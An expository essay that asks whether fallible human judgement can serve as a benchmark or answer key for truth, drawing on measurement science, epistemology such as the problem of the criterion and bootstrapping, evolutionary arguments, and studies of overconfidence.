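# Whether human judgement can serve as a benchmark for truth when people often err

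## What it takes for a judgement to serve as a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard for judging whether an answer is right or wrong. For lengths, the benchmark can be a ruler. For claims about history, medicine or the meaning of a sentence, it is usually an answer that a person has already given. Teachers mark exams against a colleague's solutions, and AI developers score a system's output against labels from human workers. An answer key is a set of answers that people treat as correct when they score others. Developers often call it "ground truth", which *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) describes as the "reality" against which they want to measure a model.

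People write the answer keys, and people are often wrong. When a machine's answer is marked wrong because it differs from the key, the mistake may be in the key. A key can also be incomplete even if every entry is correct. Munn and colleagues cite research by Lebovitz and others on AI models that failed unexpectedly in real healthcare settings because the ground truth included what doctors conclude but left out how they work, which rests on years of practice.

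Frequent human error does not seem enough to rule out human judgement as a standard. Every measuring instrument has some error too, and measurement specialists have worked out in some detail when a flawed instrument is still good enough to use.

### Truth, evidence and verdict

Suppose someone tosses a coin and walks off without looking at it. The claim that it shows heads is already true or false, even if no one can ever find out. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, where truth depends on "how things are, not how they can be shown to be". If a bystander glimpsed the coin and announces "tails", the glimpse is evidence and the announcement is a verdict, but neither affects which side the coin shows.

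A verdict can be true even when the evidence for it is bad. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a lawyer uses sophistry to talk a jury into a belief that happens to be true. A careful judgement can also be false, as when a doctor reaches the verdict that a scan supports but a clerk has put the wrong patient's name on it. Fred Dretske's 1971 account of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, gives a strict test for good evidence: the person's reasons would not hold unless the claim were true. The lawyer's speech fails that test, since he would presumably have made much the same speech for a false claim.

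Scoring an answer against a key compares two verdicts. On a yes-or-no question with a definite answer, a mismatch means that exactly one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which. If the verdicts match, both are right or both are wrong, and they may still rest on different evidence. Researchers writing in Scientific American found that language models often match human responses for reasons quite unlike human reasoning.

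Metrology, the science of measurement, has the same problem. De Courtenay and Grégis (2017) describe the difficulty of assessing whether a result is correct by reference to a true value that nobody knows or can know. One response, which they set out to challenge, is to stop talking about error and treat a measurement as a rational expression of what the measurer knows. Whatever its merits in a laboratory, this response would have a serious drawback for claims in general, because someone who gives up the notion of a true answer can no longer say that everyone once agreed on something and was mistaken.

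The International Vocabulary of Metrology (JCGM, 2012) defines error as the measured value minus a reference value, so whether anyone knows the error depends on the reference. If the reference is the true value, which on the traditional approach is "in practice, unknowable", nobody knows the error. If the reference is a value that people have fixed by agreement, such as 9.80665 metres per second squared for the standard acceleration of free fall, anyone with the measured value can calculate the error. An answer key is an agreed reference. It may be a good estimate of the truth, but scorers who compute departures from it, however precisely, are measuring distance from the agreement. The Vocabulary discourages the phrase "conventional true quantity value" for agreed values, and "ground truth" seems open to the same complaint.

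An answer can differ from the answer key without anyone having made a mistake. A steel rod is slightly longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so two people who measure "the length of the rod" at different temperatures can get different results and both be right. JCGM calls the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete definition "definitional uncertainty", and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. Questions for human judges have a lot of this uncertainty. "Is coffee bad for the heart?" has no single true answer until someone specifies how much coffee and whose heart.

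### What a usable instrument needs

In 1973, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). The comparison is useful because it is fairly clear what a thermometer needs before anyone can use it as a standard.

A thermometer's reading has to depend on the temperature. A dial with "20 °C" painted on it is useless as a thermometer, even though it is exactly right whenever the room is at 20 °C. Robert Nozick's condition on knowledge (1981), which philosophers call sensitivity, similarly requires belief to depend on the truth. If the claim had been false, the person would not have believed it. A judge who accepts every claim never rejects a true one, but fails this condition completely.

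Users of a benchmark also have to know roughly how far off it can be. Laurence BonJour (1980) imagined a clairvoyant, Norman, whose power is perfectly reliable but who has no evidence for or against his having it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought the belief unjustified, and philosophers who base justification on reliability have offered several replies. Whether or not the belief is justified, it is useless as a benchmark, because someone checking a report of the President's movements would have no reason to check it against Norman's hunch rather than a stranger's.

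Calibration overcomes Norman's problem for instruments. In metrology, this means comparing an instrument's indications with standards of known value, then using the comparison to convert later indications into results. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) emphasizes the conditions under which a calibration is valid. The same caution applies to people. For example, a doctor's record in diagnosing common rashes is weak evidence of how accurately she diagnoses rare tumours.

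The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too heavy on average, and its readings scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. Averaging a hundred independent weighings reduces the scatter to about 0.05 kg, but the result is still about 2 kg too heavy. The scatter is random error, while the 2 kg offset is systematic error, which recurs in the same direction and so does not cancel when readings are repeated or pooled. JCGM defines precision as the closeness of repeated readings to one another, and trueness as the closeness of their long-run average to a reference value. Repeatability is precision when the same operator repeats the same procedure on the same equipment over a short time.

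A human judge is repeatable if they give the same verdict when asked about the same claim again. This is easy to achieve, since a person with a firm false belief will repeat it for decades.

A systematic error doesn't necessarily disqualify an instrument. If a scale always reads 2 kg too high, its owner can subtract 2 kg. JCGM notes that a correction can compensate for a known systematic error, though it adds that such errors and their causes can also be unknown. An unknown error is more harmful because no one can detect it from the readings alone. A second instrument may expose it if the two have independent errors, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Comparing two scales from the same faulty batch wouldn't expose the error, because both would have it.

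A benchmark does not have to be perfect. Laboratories assess their ordinary procedures against what JCGM calls a reference measurement procedure, whose results need only be accepted as "fit for their intended use". If true values are unknowable, laboratories that insisted on references known to be free of error would have none. How much error is tolerable depends on the use, so a scale that is accurate enough for flour may not be accurate enough for a pharmacist. But uncertainty necessarily grows along a chain of calibrations, from the first reference down to the instrument in daily use. If people score a machine only against human answers, the resulting grade therefore cannot be more certain than those answers are.

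### Reliability and base rates

The reliability of a judge or a method is the share of its verdicts that are true. (In psychological testing, the word often means something closer to repeatability.) In 1979, Alvin Goldman built a theory of justified belief on reliability. On his view, a belief is justified if a high proportion of the beliefs produced by the process that caused it are true. Perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork. Goldman left the threshold vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it well above .50 but adds that it need not reach 1.0, so a process that sometimes errs can still justify beliefs.

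A single figure for reliability leaves out a lot, because reliability depends on which cases are counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes local reliability, in situations close to the one at hand, from global reliability, across all or many uses of a method. Reliability also depends on the base rate, the share of true claims among all the claims the judge has to assess.

Take a judge who accepts 80% of the true claims she meets and rejects 70% of the false ones. She therefore accepts 30% of the false ones. Give her 1,000 claims, half of them true. She accepts 400 of the 500 true claims and 150 of the 500 false ones. Of her 550 acceptances, 400 are correct, or 73%. Nothing about the judge has to change for that figure to move:

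| Share of claims that are true | True claims accepted (of 1,000 claims) | False claims accepted | Accepted claims that are true | Rejected claims that are false | All verdicts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 150 | 73% | 78% | 75% |
| 90% | 720 | 30 | 96% | 28% | 79% |
| 10% | 80 | 270 | 23% | 97% | 71% |

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If nine in ten of the claims she judges are true, almost all the claims she accepts are true. If only one in ten is true, more than three quarters of the claims she accepts are false, because 30% of the many false claims outnumber 80% of the few true ones.

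She is 80/30, or about 2.7, times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, so her acceptance multiplies the odds of truth by about 2.7 at any base rate. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 27, which is the 23% in the table. This factor is a better measure of her as an instrument than her overall reliability. Where 90% of claims are true, a judge who accepts everything has a reliability of 90%, higher than her 79%, but his acceptance multiplies the odds by exactly one and so gives no evidence that a claim is true.

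The table's column on rejected claims is the worrying one for anyone who wants to use her verdicts as an answer key. Where 90% of the claims are true, only 28% of the claims she rejects are false. A scorer who used her key to mark people wrong for accepting those rejected claims would therefore be mistaken 72% of the time. She is still the same moderately good judge. The figure is low because her occasional errors about true claims outnumber all the false claims.

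A second judge with the same error rates can help if the two err independently. At a base rate of 10%, a claim that both accept is true 44% of the time, up from 23% with one judge. If the second judge learned from the first and shares all her mistakes, the figure stays at 23%. Asking the first judge again doesn't help either when her errors are systematic.

The judge may also state how sure she is. Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and the share of claims at that confidence that are true. Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" contains an early version of the idea. As Alvin Plantinga roughly summarises it in his Gifford Lectures, the reasonable degree of belief is the proportion of cases in which the habit behind the belief produces true beliefs. By that rule, our judge should be 73% confident in the claims she accepts when half the claims she judges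 are true. If she moves to a setting where one claim in ten is true and still states 73% confidence, she is overconfident by 50 percentage points. She will probably not notice, because judging feels the same to her as before.

All of these figures rest on the assumed 80% and 70%. Measuring those rates for a real judge requires already knowing which claims are true, and that knowledge has to come from human judgement. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and it makes it harder to answer the most basic question in the dispute, which is whether people can detect truth at all or only features that sometimes go with it. If people are as likely to accept a false claim as a true one, the multiplier for acceptance is one, and acceptance is uninformative whatever the base rate. If acceptance does depend on truth, the next question is how often people err on the claims they actually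 meet. Looking for contradictions, making an observation or asking other people might then improve on raw judgement, though some of these checks may raise confidence more than reliability. Measurement alone cannot settle whether a machine's answers should be as reliable as an ordinary person's, match what every person consulted agrees on, or meet a stricter standard than either.

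## Whether people have a sensor for truth

Eyes respond to light and skin responds to heat, but no part of the body seems to respond to truth. An argument against using human judgement as a benchmark starts from this observation:

1. People can detect a property directly only if some part of them responds to it.
2. No part of a person responds to truth as such.
3. So whenever people judge that a claim is true, they infer it from something else, such as what they see or what they already believe.
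4. Inferences like these can go wrong.
5. So human judgement cannot measure truth.

The last step does not follow. People have no known organ for sensing magnetic north, but sailors can still infer it from a compass needle, even though nearby iron can mislead them. Step 5 needs a further premise, that people cannot measure what they can only infer, which would also rule out measuring the distance to the Moon. Without that premise, the argument establishes only that people can be wrong about what is true, which hardly anyone disputes.

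Step 2 still deserves a closer look, because it is less clear than it seems what people are missing.

### What a truth sensor would add

A person with working eyes who looks at a lamp will accept the claim "the lamp is on" if it is true and reject it if it is false. Her verdict depends on the truth as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. Her eyes respond to the fact that makes this particular claim true, though she has no organ for truth in general. Her verdict also doesn't seem to be an inference, since she doesn't reason to it from premises.

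Once someone has seen that a lamp is on, a truth sensor seems to have nothing left to detect about the claim "the lamp is on". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Deflationary Theory of Truth* quotes the logician Gottlob Frege's remark that "I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "it is true that I smell the scent of violets". On this view, someone who has smelled the violets doesn't need another sense to find out that the claim is true. According to the encyclopedia's *Deflationism About Truth*, deflationists go further and hold that philosophers who look for the underlying nature of truth are looking for something that doesn't exist. If they are right, people lack a truth sensor only because there is no such property to sense. Deflationism is controversial, but even if truth is a real relation between claims and the world, people find out whether "the lamp is on"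 is true by looking at the lamp.

A truth sensor would be more useful for claims that the senses can't check. Nobody can observe what Julius Caesar ate on his last morning, or a colleague's reasons for resigning. People judge such claims from documents, testimony and general knowledge, and step 3 is plainly correct for these claims. The sensor would also settle conflicts between the senses. A straight stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, and neither sight nor touch indicates which to trust.

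A truth sensor would not be enough to make someone a benchmark. Norman, the clairvoyant who has a reliable power but no evidence of it, more or less has a truth sensor for the President's whereabouts, yet his hunches are useless for checking anyone else's reports. A person with an organ that responded to true claims would be in the same position until somebody tested it on claims already known to be true.

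### The feeling of certainty

Some philosophers have thought that people have an inner signal of truth. Zeno, who founded the Stoic school around 300 BCE, held that certain impressions show things as they are and also show that they are trustworthy. He called these cognitive impressions and advised people to believe only them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) gives the example of someone looking at her computer screen as she types. If she glances out of the window and thinks a distant figure is a friend, she may be right, but the impression is probably not cognitive.

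Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy, replied that a false impression could feel exactly like a cognitive one. A related example, perhaps from the later Academic Carneades, is a pair of eggs. Someone with a perfectly clear view of one egg could have had the same experience while looking at the other, so she can't tell from the clarity of her view which egg it is. One Stoic definition seems to answer this objection by adding that a cognitive impression is of a kind that could not arise from what is not. This excludes false impressions by definition, but knowing the definition doesn't help her tell which egg she is looking at.

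In "The Will to Believe" (1896), reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*, William James wrote that when people feel certain, something "gives a click inside of us". He thought that everyone trusts this click by instinct, but that on reflection nobody should. To show why, he listed many opposed doctrines that somebody had found completely certain. Some people were certain that the world is rational through and through, and others that it is a brute fact; some that there is a personal God, and others that a personal God is inconceivable. The two doctrines in each pair can't both be true, so people have felt the click about many falsehoods. James added that philosophers had never agreed on a concrete test to replace it. He still wasn't a sceptic, and thought people could know something without knowing for certain that they knew it.

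The eggs and the list of doctrines are good evidence that the click is fallible, but much weaker evidence that it is useless. If it were only as accurate as the judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, it would still multiply the odds that a claim is true by about 2.7. James's examples also come from metaphysics and religion, where the click may be less reliable than it is for lamps. To find the actual percentages, we would have to count how often the click accompanies true claims and how often it accompanies false ones, using a way to tell them apart that doesn't rely on the click.

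### The problem of the criterion

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of the second century CE, turned this difficulty into a general argument. Sankey (2011), in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*, traces it through Sextus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. A tower looks round from a distance and square from close up. If two observers disagree about it, neither can act as judge, since each is a party to the dispute. They need a criterion of truth, meaning a rule or method for telling true claims from false ones. But philosophers disagree about criteria too, so anyone who proposes one has to defend it, and Sextus thought that every defence fails in one of three ways:

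- The defender offers a proof of the criterion. To tell that the proof is sound, he needs a criterion, so he is arguing in a circle.
- He supports the criterion with a second one, which needs a third, and so on without end.
- He simply assumes the criterion, and so gives nobody a reason to accept it.

Sankey points out that the same dead ends threaten the defence of any belief at all, whether or not anyone mentions criteria.

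The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm did most to bring the problem of the criterion back into modern philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reduces its many versions to two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? People seem to need a method before they can pick out truths, and some truths before they can tell whether a method works. *The Inevitability of Skepticism* (Talvinen, 2009) compares this to sorting apples. A sorter can explain that good apples look, smell and taste different from bad ones, but it is much harder to say what marks a good belief. A sorter who doubts her rule can also test it by biting into an apple, while testing a rule for sorting beliefs seems to require other beliefs.

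Answer keys raise a small version of the problem. A school can test whether prospective examiners are competent by having them mark exam scripts whose correct marks it already has. But somebody decided those marks, and the school trusted that person because earlier examiners had found her competent.

Chisholm thought there were only three responses. The sceptic accepts that each question needs an answer to the other first, and concludes that nobody can answer either. The sceptic therefore gives up a great deal, the claim about the lamp as well as the claims about God. Ancient opponents objected that a person without beliefs could not even act. Arcesilaus answered that a sceptic can follow whatever seems reasonable without affirming that it is true, and so can still leave a room by the door. This may be enough for everyday action, though not for a benchmark, since a sceptical examiner could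 rank answers by how plausible they seemed but could never mark one wrong. Chisholm himself objected that the sceptic also assumes without argument that neither question can be answered independently of the other.

The methodist starts with a method and accepts whatever results it gives. An empiricist, for example, might adopt the rule that people should believe only what they can trace to sense experience. Chisholm complained that such a rule is very broad and completely arbitrary, and he thought it would exclude much of what people ordinarily think they know. A stricter rule, to accept only what is absolutely certain, would require rejecting nearly every claim about the physical world. Most people would take that as a sign that the rule is bad, but a strict methodist cannot judge a rule by its results.

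The particularist, whose side Chisholm took, starts by assuming particular things, such as that she has two hands and had breakfast, and then looks for a method that gets such cases right. Her starting cases have no support. She cannot defend them by appeal to a method without giving up particularism, and Chisholm's main positive argument, that "we do know many things, after all", restates the assumption. The philosopher Robert Amico called the solution unacceptable, partly for this reason. Chisholm conceded that the problem itself "has no solution", but replied that a particularist can at least develop a reasonable account of knowledge.

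People also differ over which cases are obvious, which is a problem when the aim is a shared benchmark. If an astrologer includes last year's successful horoscopes among the obvious cases she starts from, she will arrive at a method that supports astrology.

Other philosophers have rejected Chisholm's three options. One alternative, called reflective equilibrium, is to start with cases and rules together and revise both until they give the best overall explanation. Examiners do something similar when all the strongest students get question 14 wrong according to the answer key. They recheck the key and sometimes find that it is wrong. At other times they keep the key and lower their opinion of the students. The advantage over methodism and particularism is that no single case or rule has to be right from the outset. The worry is that a set of beliefs can fit together well and still be false.

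Talvinen sides with the sceptics. He argues that people may know most of what they think they know, but they cannot tell whether they do, and so they cannot say that they know anything. This seems too strict a condition for using a benchmark, because it requires people to certify all their beliefs without relying on any of them. An examiner who wants to know whether question 14 has a mistake needs much less than that.

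### Checking a faculty against itself

Suppose a man tests his colour vision by writing down the colours of 100 paint samples, then checks his answers by looking at the samples again. His answers could all match even if he were colour-blind, so a perfect score wouldn't show that his colour vision is reliable.

The philosopher William Alston called this epistemic circularity, which means using a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out his version, a track-record argument for sense perception as a whole. Someone takes a sample of beliefs that people have formed by perception and uses the proportion that are true to estimate how reliable perception is. The only way to check these beliefs seems to be to look, listen or touch again. The argument doesn't commit the textbook fallacy of putting the conclusion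 among the premises, which are all of the form "he judged that sample 1 was red, and it was red". But if a critic kept challenging those premises, the defender would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of perception.

The man with the paint samples can check his colour vision with an instrument that measures wavelengths and prints a number. He needs his eyes to read the number, but he doesn't need his colour vision. Alston argued that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning have no such independent check, because nobody can show that any of them is reliable without relying on that same source at some point. A test of memory, for instance, is useless to someone who can't remember what the test was.

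Alston thought that a circular argument could still justify its conclusion. Like Goldman, he was a reliabilist, so he thought a belief could be justified even if the believer had never checked its source. If perception is reliable, then the premises of the track-record argument are justified, and someone can reason from them to the conclusion that perception is reliable. This result did not satisfy him, and he compared it to offering "a stone instead of bread". A crystal-ball gazer could equally claim that, if crystal balls are reliable, their record will show it. People ask about reliability because they want to know which sources to trust, but the same argument can be made for any source.

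Jonathan Vogel pressed the objection in 2000 with the example of a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge shows. The gauge is highly reliable, but she has no idea that it is. One day she looks at it and forms two beliefs, that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. She infers from these that the gauge was right this time. She does this on many other days, finds the gauge right every time, and concludes that it is reliable. Each step relies on her eyesight, the gauge or inductive reasoning, all of which are reliable. So reliabilism appears to imply that she now knows the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank. Vogel called this bootstrapping and took it as proof that reliabilism is wrong.

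The procedure is bad because it could only have produced one result. If the gauge had been stuck at "full" for a year, Roxanne would still have recorded a perfect score for it.

It is harder to say what principle would forbid her reasoning. Stewart Cohen considered the requirement that a source can give people knowledge only if they know that it is reliable. To exclude bootstrapping, they would have to know this before they learn anything from the source. But to find out that a source is reliable, they apparently need to know that some of its results are true, and they would have to learn this from another source that they already knew to be reliable. Since people have only a few sources, they soon run out. The requirement therefore brings back the problem of the criterion, and people would know nothing.

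Reliabilists can answer that some circularity is better than the alternative, which is to have no knowledge at all. They can also explain part of what is wrong with circular arguments. Such arguments can't persuade anyone who doubts the source, since a doubter will reject the premises as well. They also can't remove a positive reason for doubt. If a mechanic tells Roxanne that gauges of this model tend to stick, she can't rule that out by consulting the gauge. In Vogel's story, however, nobody doubts the gauge or has a reason to. Roxanne just doesn't know whether it is reliable, and it still seems wrong that she could find out so easily.

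Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher of common sense, said that using reason to show that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest, since a liar would also say yes. Reid's followers conclude that trust in the basic faculties is a starting point, much like Chisholm's particular cases, and neither came from an argument nor needs one. Reid also asked why a sceptic should trust reason over perception when both have the same source, which is a fair objection to sceptics who use reasoning to cast doubt on the senses. But the crystal-ball gazer can call her own faculty a starting point too, and a Reidian has to explain why she isn't entitled to. The usual answer is that practically everyone relies on perception and nobody can stop. This shows that relying on perception is hard to avoid, but not that it leads to the truth.

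Coherentists hold that people come to know particular facts and the reliability of their sources at the same time, once their whole system of beliefs fits together well enough, rather than learning the facts first. James Van Cleve objected that this leaves bootstrapping just as easy, because Roxanne goes through the same steps and only the point at which her beliefs count as knowledge changes. The same objection applies to Ernest Sosa's version, in which ordinary reliable belief becomes a higher, "reflective" kind of knowledge when the believer also has a coherent view of her own reliability.

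The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds none of these replies completely satisfactory. Whichever reply is best, perception differs from Roxanne's gauge in a way that matters for choosing a benchmark, because perception can fail its own tests. Sight and touch could have conflicted about nearly everything, and predictions based on what people saw yesterday could have failed today. Passing tests it could have failed is some evidence that perception is reliable, even if people had to use perception to check the results.

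### Whether evolution would favour true beliefs

Using natural selection to defend the reliability of human faculties is also circular, because biologists learned about evolution by using their eyes and their reason. The argument is that animals with false beliefs tend to die young, so people, who descend from survivors, ought to have fairly reliable faculties. Some philosophers and scientists think that the theory of evolution, taken on its own terms, instead gives us reason to doubt that our faculties are reliable.

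Alvin Plantinga gave the best-known philosophical version in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). Natural selection acts on beliefs only through their effects on behaviour. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who would love to be eaten by a tiger. When he meets one, he thinks it is unlikely to eat him, so he runs off to look for a better prospect. He survives despite his false belief and absurd desire. Since many combinations of belief and desire produce the same behaviour, Plantinga argued that the probability that human faculties are reliable, given evolution and no God to guide it, is either low or impossible to estimate. He concluded that anyone who accepts both evolution and the absence of a God has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including those two. As with Roxanne's mechanic, they can't remove the doubt by using the faculties in doubt.

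In a later version of the argument, Plantinga supposes that the content of beliefs makes no difference to behaviour, so that each belief is as likely to be false as true. The chance that at least three quarters of 1,000 independent beliefs are true is then less than 1 in 10^58. The arithmetic is correct, but the chance is so small mainly because he assumes the beliefs are independent. People form thousands of beliefs with the same pair of eyes, and those beliefs tend to be true or false together. If a single coin toss decided whether the eyes were reliable, the chance that most of them were true would be one half.

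The assumption that content makes no difference is also doubtful, and the story about Paul doesn't support it. His false belief saves him once, but he will also have to keep his children away from tigers, avoid their tracks and warn his neighbours. For each of these, he would need another odd desire or false belief that happens to produce the right action. Someone could invent a complete set, but a brain that registers where the tigers are and prefers to stay alive would deal with all of these situations and with new ones. As W. V. Quine remarked in 1969, creatures whose inductions keep going wrong tend to die before they reproduce.

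Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, and Chetan Prakash, a mathematician, make a more precise argument about perception. They and their colleagues compare creatures that see the world accurately with creatures that see only how much benefit things offer. In their simulations, the second kind often drive the first to extinction. A simple example, not theirs, shows why. A creature chooses between two pools, each equally likely to be any depth from 1 to 8. Its brain has room for two labels. Drinking is best at middling depths, because shallow pools are foul and deep ones are easy to drown in. An accurate creature labels depths 1 to 4 "shallow" and depths 5 to 8 "deep". Its rival labels depths 3 to 6 "good" and the rest "bad".

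For drinking, the accurate labels are worthless, because shallow and deep pools have the same average benefit. The rival picks a "good" pool whenever there is one and does better than chance. But creatures use pools for other things too. If this one also wades across them, which is easier when they are shallow, and catches fish, which are more plentiful when they are deep, the averages are as follows:

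| Use of the pool | Benefit at depths 1 to 8 | Choosing at random | "Shallow" and "deep" | "Good" and "bad" to drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Crossing | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Fishing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The accurate creature does worse than the other if they only drink from the pools, equally well if they drink and cross in equal measure, and better if they put the pools to all three uses. Accurate perception is useful for many purposes at once, unlike a label for one kind of benefit, which is useful only for that purpose and similar ones. This is the main reply to Hoffman and Prakash, but it has limits. In the example, the best pair of labels for all three uses together sorts the pools by depth, but puts the boundary between 3 and 4 (or, equally well, between 5 and 6) rather than in the middle.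 So selection would preserve the order of depths but adjust the categories to suit the creature's needs.

"Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception", by Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues, proves a more general result, which covers all possible ways of assigning benefits to states of the world and all prior probabilities of those states. If a creature has *n* possible sensory states, the probability that the "fitness" strategy does strictly better than the "truth" strategy is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), which is 78% for 10 states and 98% for 100. Two features of the model explain much of this advantage. First, the "truth" strategy considers only the benefit of the most probable state of the world behind each sensory state, while the "fitness" strategy averages the benefit over every state that might be behind it. Any decision theorist would recommend averaging, and a creature with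 accurate beliefs about the probabilities could do it too. Second, the theorem counts every assignment of benefits equally, including wildly irregular ones, whereas in nature similar quantities of food or water usually have similar effects.

Hoffman and Prakash also face a version of Plantinga's problem. If perception hides the real world, it is hard to see how biologists could have discovered that organisms, resources and competition exist. Hoffman answers that the theorem is mathematics, and that selection may have favoured accuracy more in reasoning than in perception. This defends the theorem but not the claim that it describes human beings, which rests on observation.

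A better-supported worry is that some errors do much more harm than others. Talvinen mentions the familiar mistake of taking a crooked twig for a snake. If running from a twig does a hundredth as much harm as a bite, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above about 1%. A species that believed "snake" every time it ran would be well adapted even though that belief was almost always false. But it could also run while correctly believing that the thing is probably a twig. Selection for caution alone does not determine which of these evolves, so people have to measure how much error evolution has left in human judgement.

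The reply from successful action is also much stronger for some claims than for others. It gives good reason to expect that people are usually right about the position of nearby objects, because their ancestors constantly acted on such beliefs. It gives almost no reason to expect that they are right about the age of the Earth, which nearly everyone got wrong for most of history without endangering their survival.

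## How many human beliefs are false, and how anyone can tell

When people disagree about a factual question, some of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose 50% of people give one answer, 30% a second and 20% a third, and no two of the answers can both be true. If the largest group is right, 50% of people are wrong. If the smallest is right, 80% are wrong, and if all three answers are false, everyone is. So at least 50% are wrong. In general, the share of people who are wrong is at least 100% minus the share in the largest group.

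This count doesn't show who is mistaken. Each group can accept the arithmetic and conclude that the others are wrong.

The minimum also depends on how many answers the question allows. It cannot exceed 50% for a yes-or-no question. If a thousand people guess the exact number of beans in a jar, nearly all must be wrong, but many may be off by only a few.

Religion is the usual example of widespread error. Christians, the largest religious group, are a little under a third of the world's population. Traditional Christianity teaches that Jesus was God incarnate, Islam teaches that he was a prophet and not divine, and atheists think there is no God. If everyone accepted the full teaching of their own tradition, at least two thirds of the world would be wrong about something important. The figure is lower for broader questions, such as whether one God made the world, because Christians and Muslims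 agree on the answer. Many people also don't accept everything their tradition teaches, and pluralists such as the philosopher John Hick think the major religions are different responses to a single reality that none of them describes literally. An atheist can use the count to show that many believers are mistaken about God, but atheists are a minority too, so the count doesn't favour any side.

False beliefs are harder to count in political disagreements. Two people who disagree about whether a city should raise its minimum wage may expect the same effects but care about different ones. Philosophers dispute whether claims about what a city should do can be true or false, so it is unclear whether one of the two must be mistaken. But if 45% of people say the last rise reduced employment and 55% say it didn't, at least 45% are wrong about a matter of fact.

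None of this shows what share of all human beliefs is false. People notice the questions they disagree about, but a great many others, such as whether the lamp is on, never come up because everyone agrees.

### The preface paradox

Logic alone can also show that one of a person's beliefs is false. In 1965, the logician David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in her book. She also knows that long books contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers must contain some. Each of her beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true, because the preface is false if every claim in the book is true.

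The arithmetic supports the preface. If the book makes 1,000 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. She should expect about ten mistakes. Independence matters, as it did in Plantinga's calculation about evolved beliefs. If she took every claim from one archive, which has a 1% chance of being a forgery and is otherwise accurate, the chance of a book with no mistakes would be 99%.

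One response is that belief comes in degrees. The author can be 99% sure of each claim and more than 99.99% sure that at least one is false, which is consistent with probability theory. Other philosophers treat belief as all-or-nothing but deny that if it is reasonable to believe each of many claims, it must also be reasonable to believe that they are all true. On either view, she shouldn't delete the preface to make her beliefs consistent, since it is probably the best-supported sentence in the book. She also shouldn't delete every claim that might be false, because that would remove almost all of the book.

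It can be reasonable to believe a thousand things while also believing that some of them are false. A person who is 99% sure of each one should expect about ten mistakes, assuming that the claims she is 99% sure of are true 99% of the time.

### How often confident people are wrong

In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how often people are right when they are certain. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. When they said 100%, they were right only about 70 to 85% of the time. Psychologists call this overconfidence, and many later studies have found it too.

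*The UK is overconfident* (Egan, 2024) reports a survey of 2,024 UK adults, a roughly representative sample and a much broader group than the university students used in most of this literature. Each participant judged 30 statements true or false and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (no idea) to 100% (totally sure). On average, they were 83% confident and 68% correct. About four in five were overconfident by at least 5 percentage points, while 16% had confidence within 5 points of their accuracy.

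Accuracy varied widely between statements. Of the respondents, 93% knew that Bangalore is not in Australia, but only 54% said that Will Smith won the 2022 Oscar for Best Actor, with an average confidence of 74%. Egan also used two lists of statements. People who saw the harder list got 65.5% right, compared with 70.2% for the other list. The two groups were almost equally confident, so respondents seem not to have noticed when they had the harder list.

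Some wrong answers are guesses rather than false beliefs. A person with no idea is right half the time on a true-or-false question, so Egan's 32% error rate could in principle come entirely from guesses, if 64% of answers were guesses. But people who know they are guessing should report 50% confidence. In a crude model where every answer is either a guess at 50% confidence or a certainty at 100%, average confidence would then have been 68%. Under the same model, the actual average of 83% implies that 34% of answers were guesses, which would account for about half of the mistakes. People would have been sure of the other half, and those mistakes would make up nearly a quarter of the answers they were sure of. This is close to what Fischhoff and colleagues found.

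Expertise doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. Egan cites a 2008 analysis by Lin and Bier of over 5,000 estimates from 27 technical panels, on subjects from toxic chemicals to volcanoes. The experts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value, but only 58% of the true values fell inside them. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, all three groups regularly get feedback on their judgements. A forecaster who says there is a 90% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, while someone who is sure about the Oscars may never find out that they were wrong.

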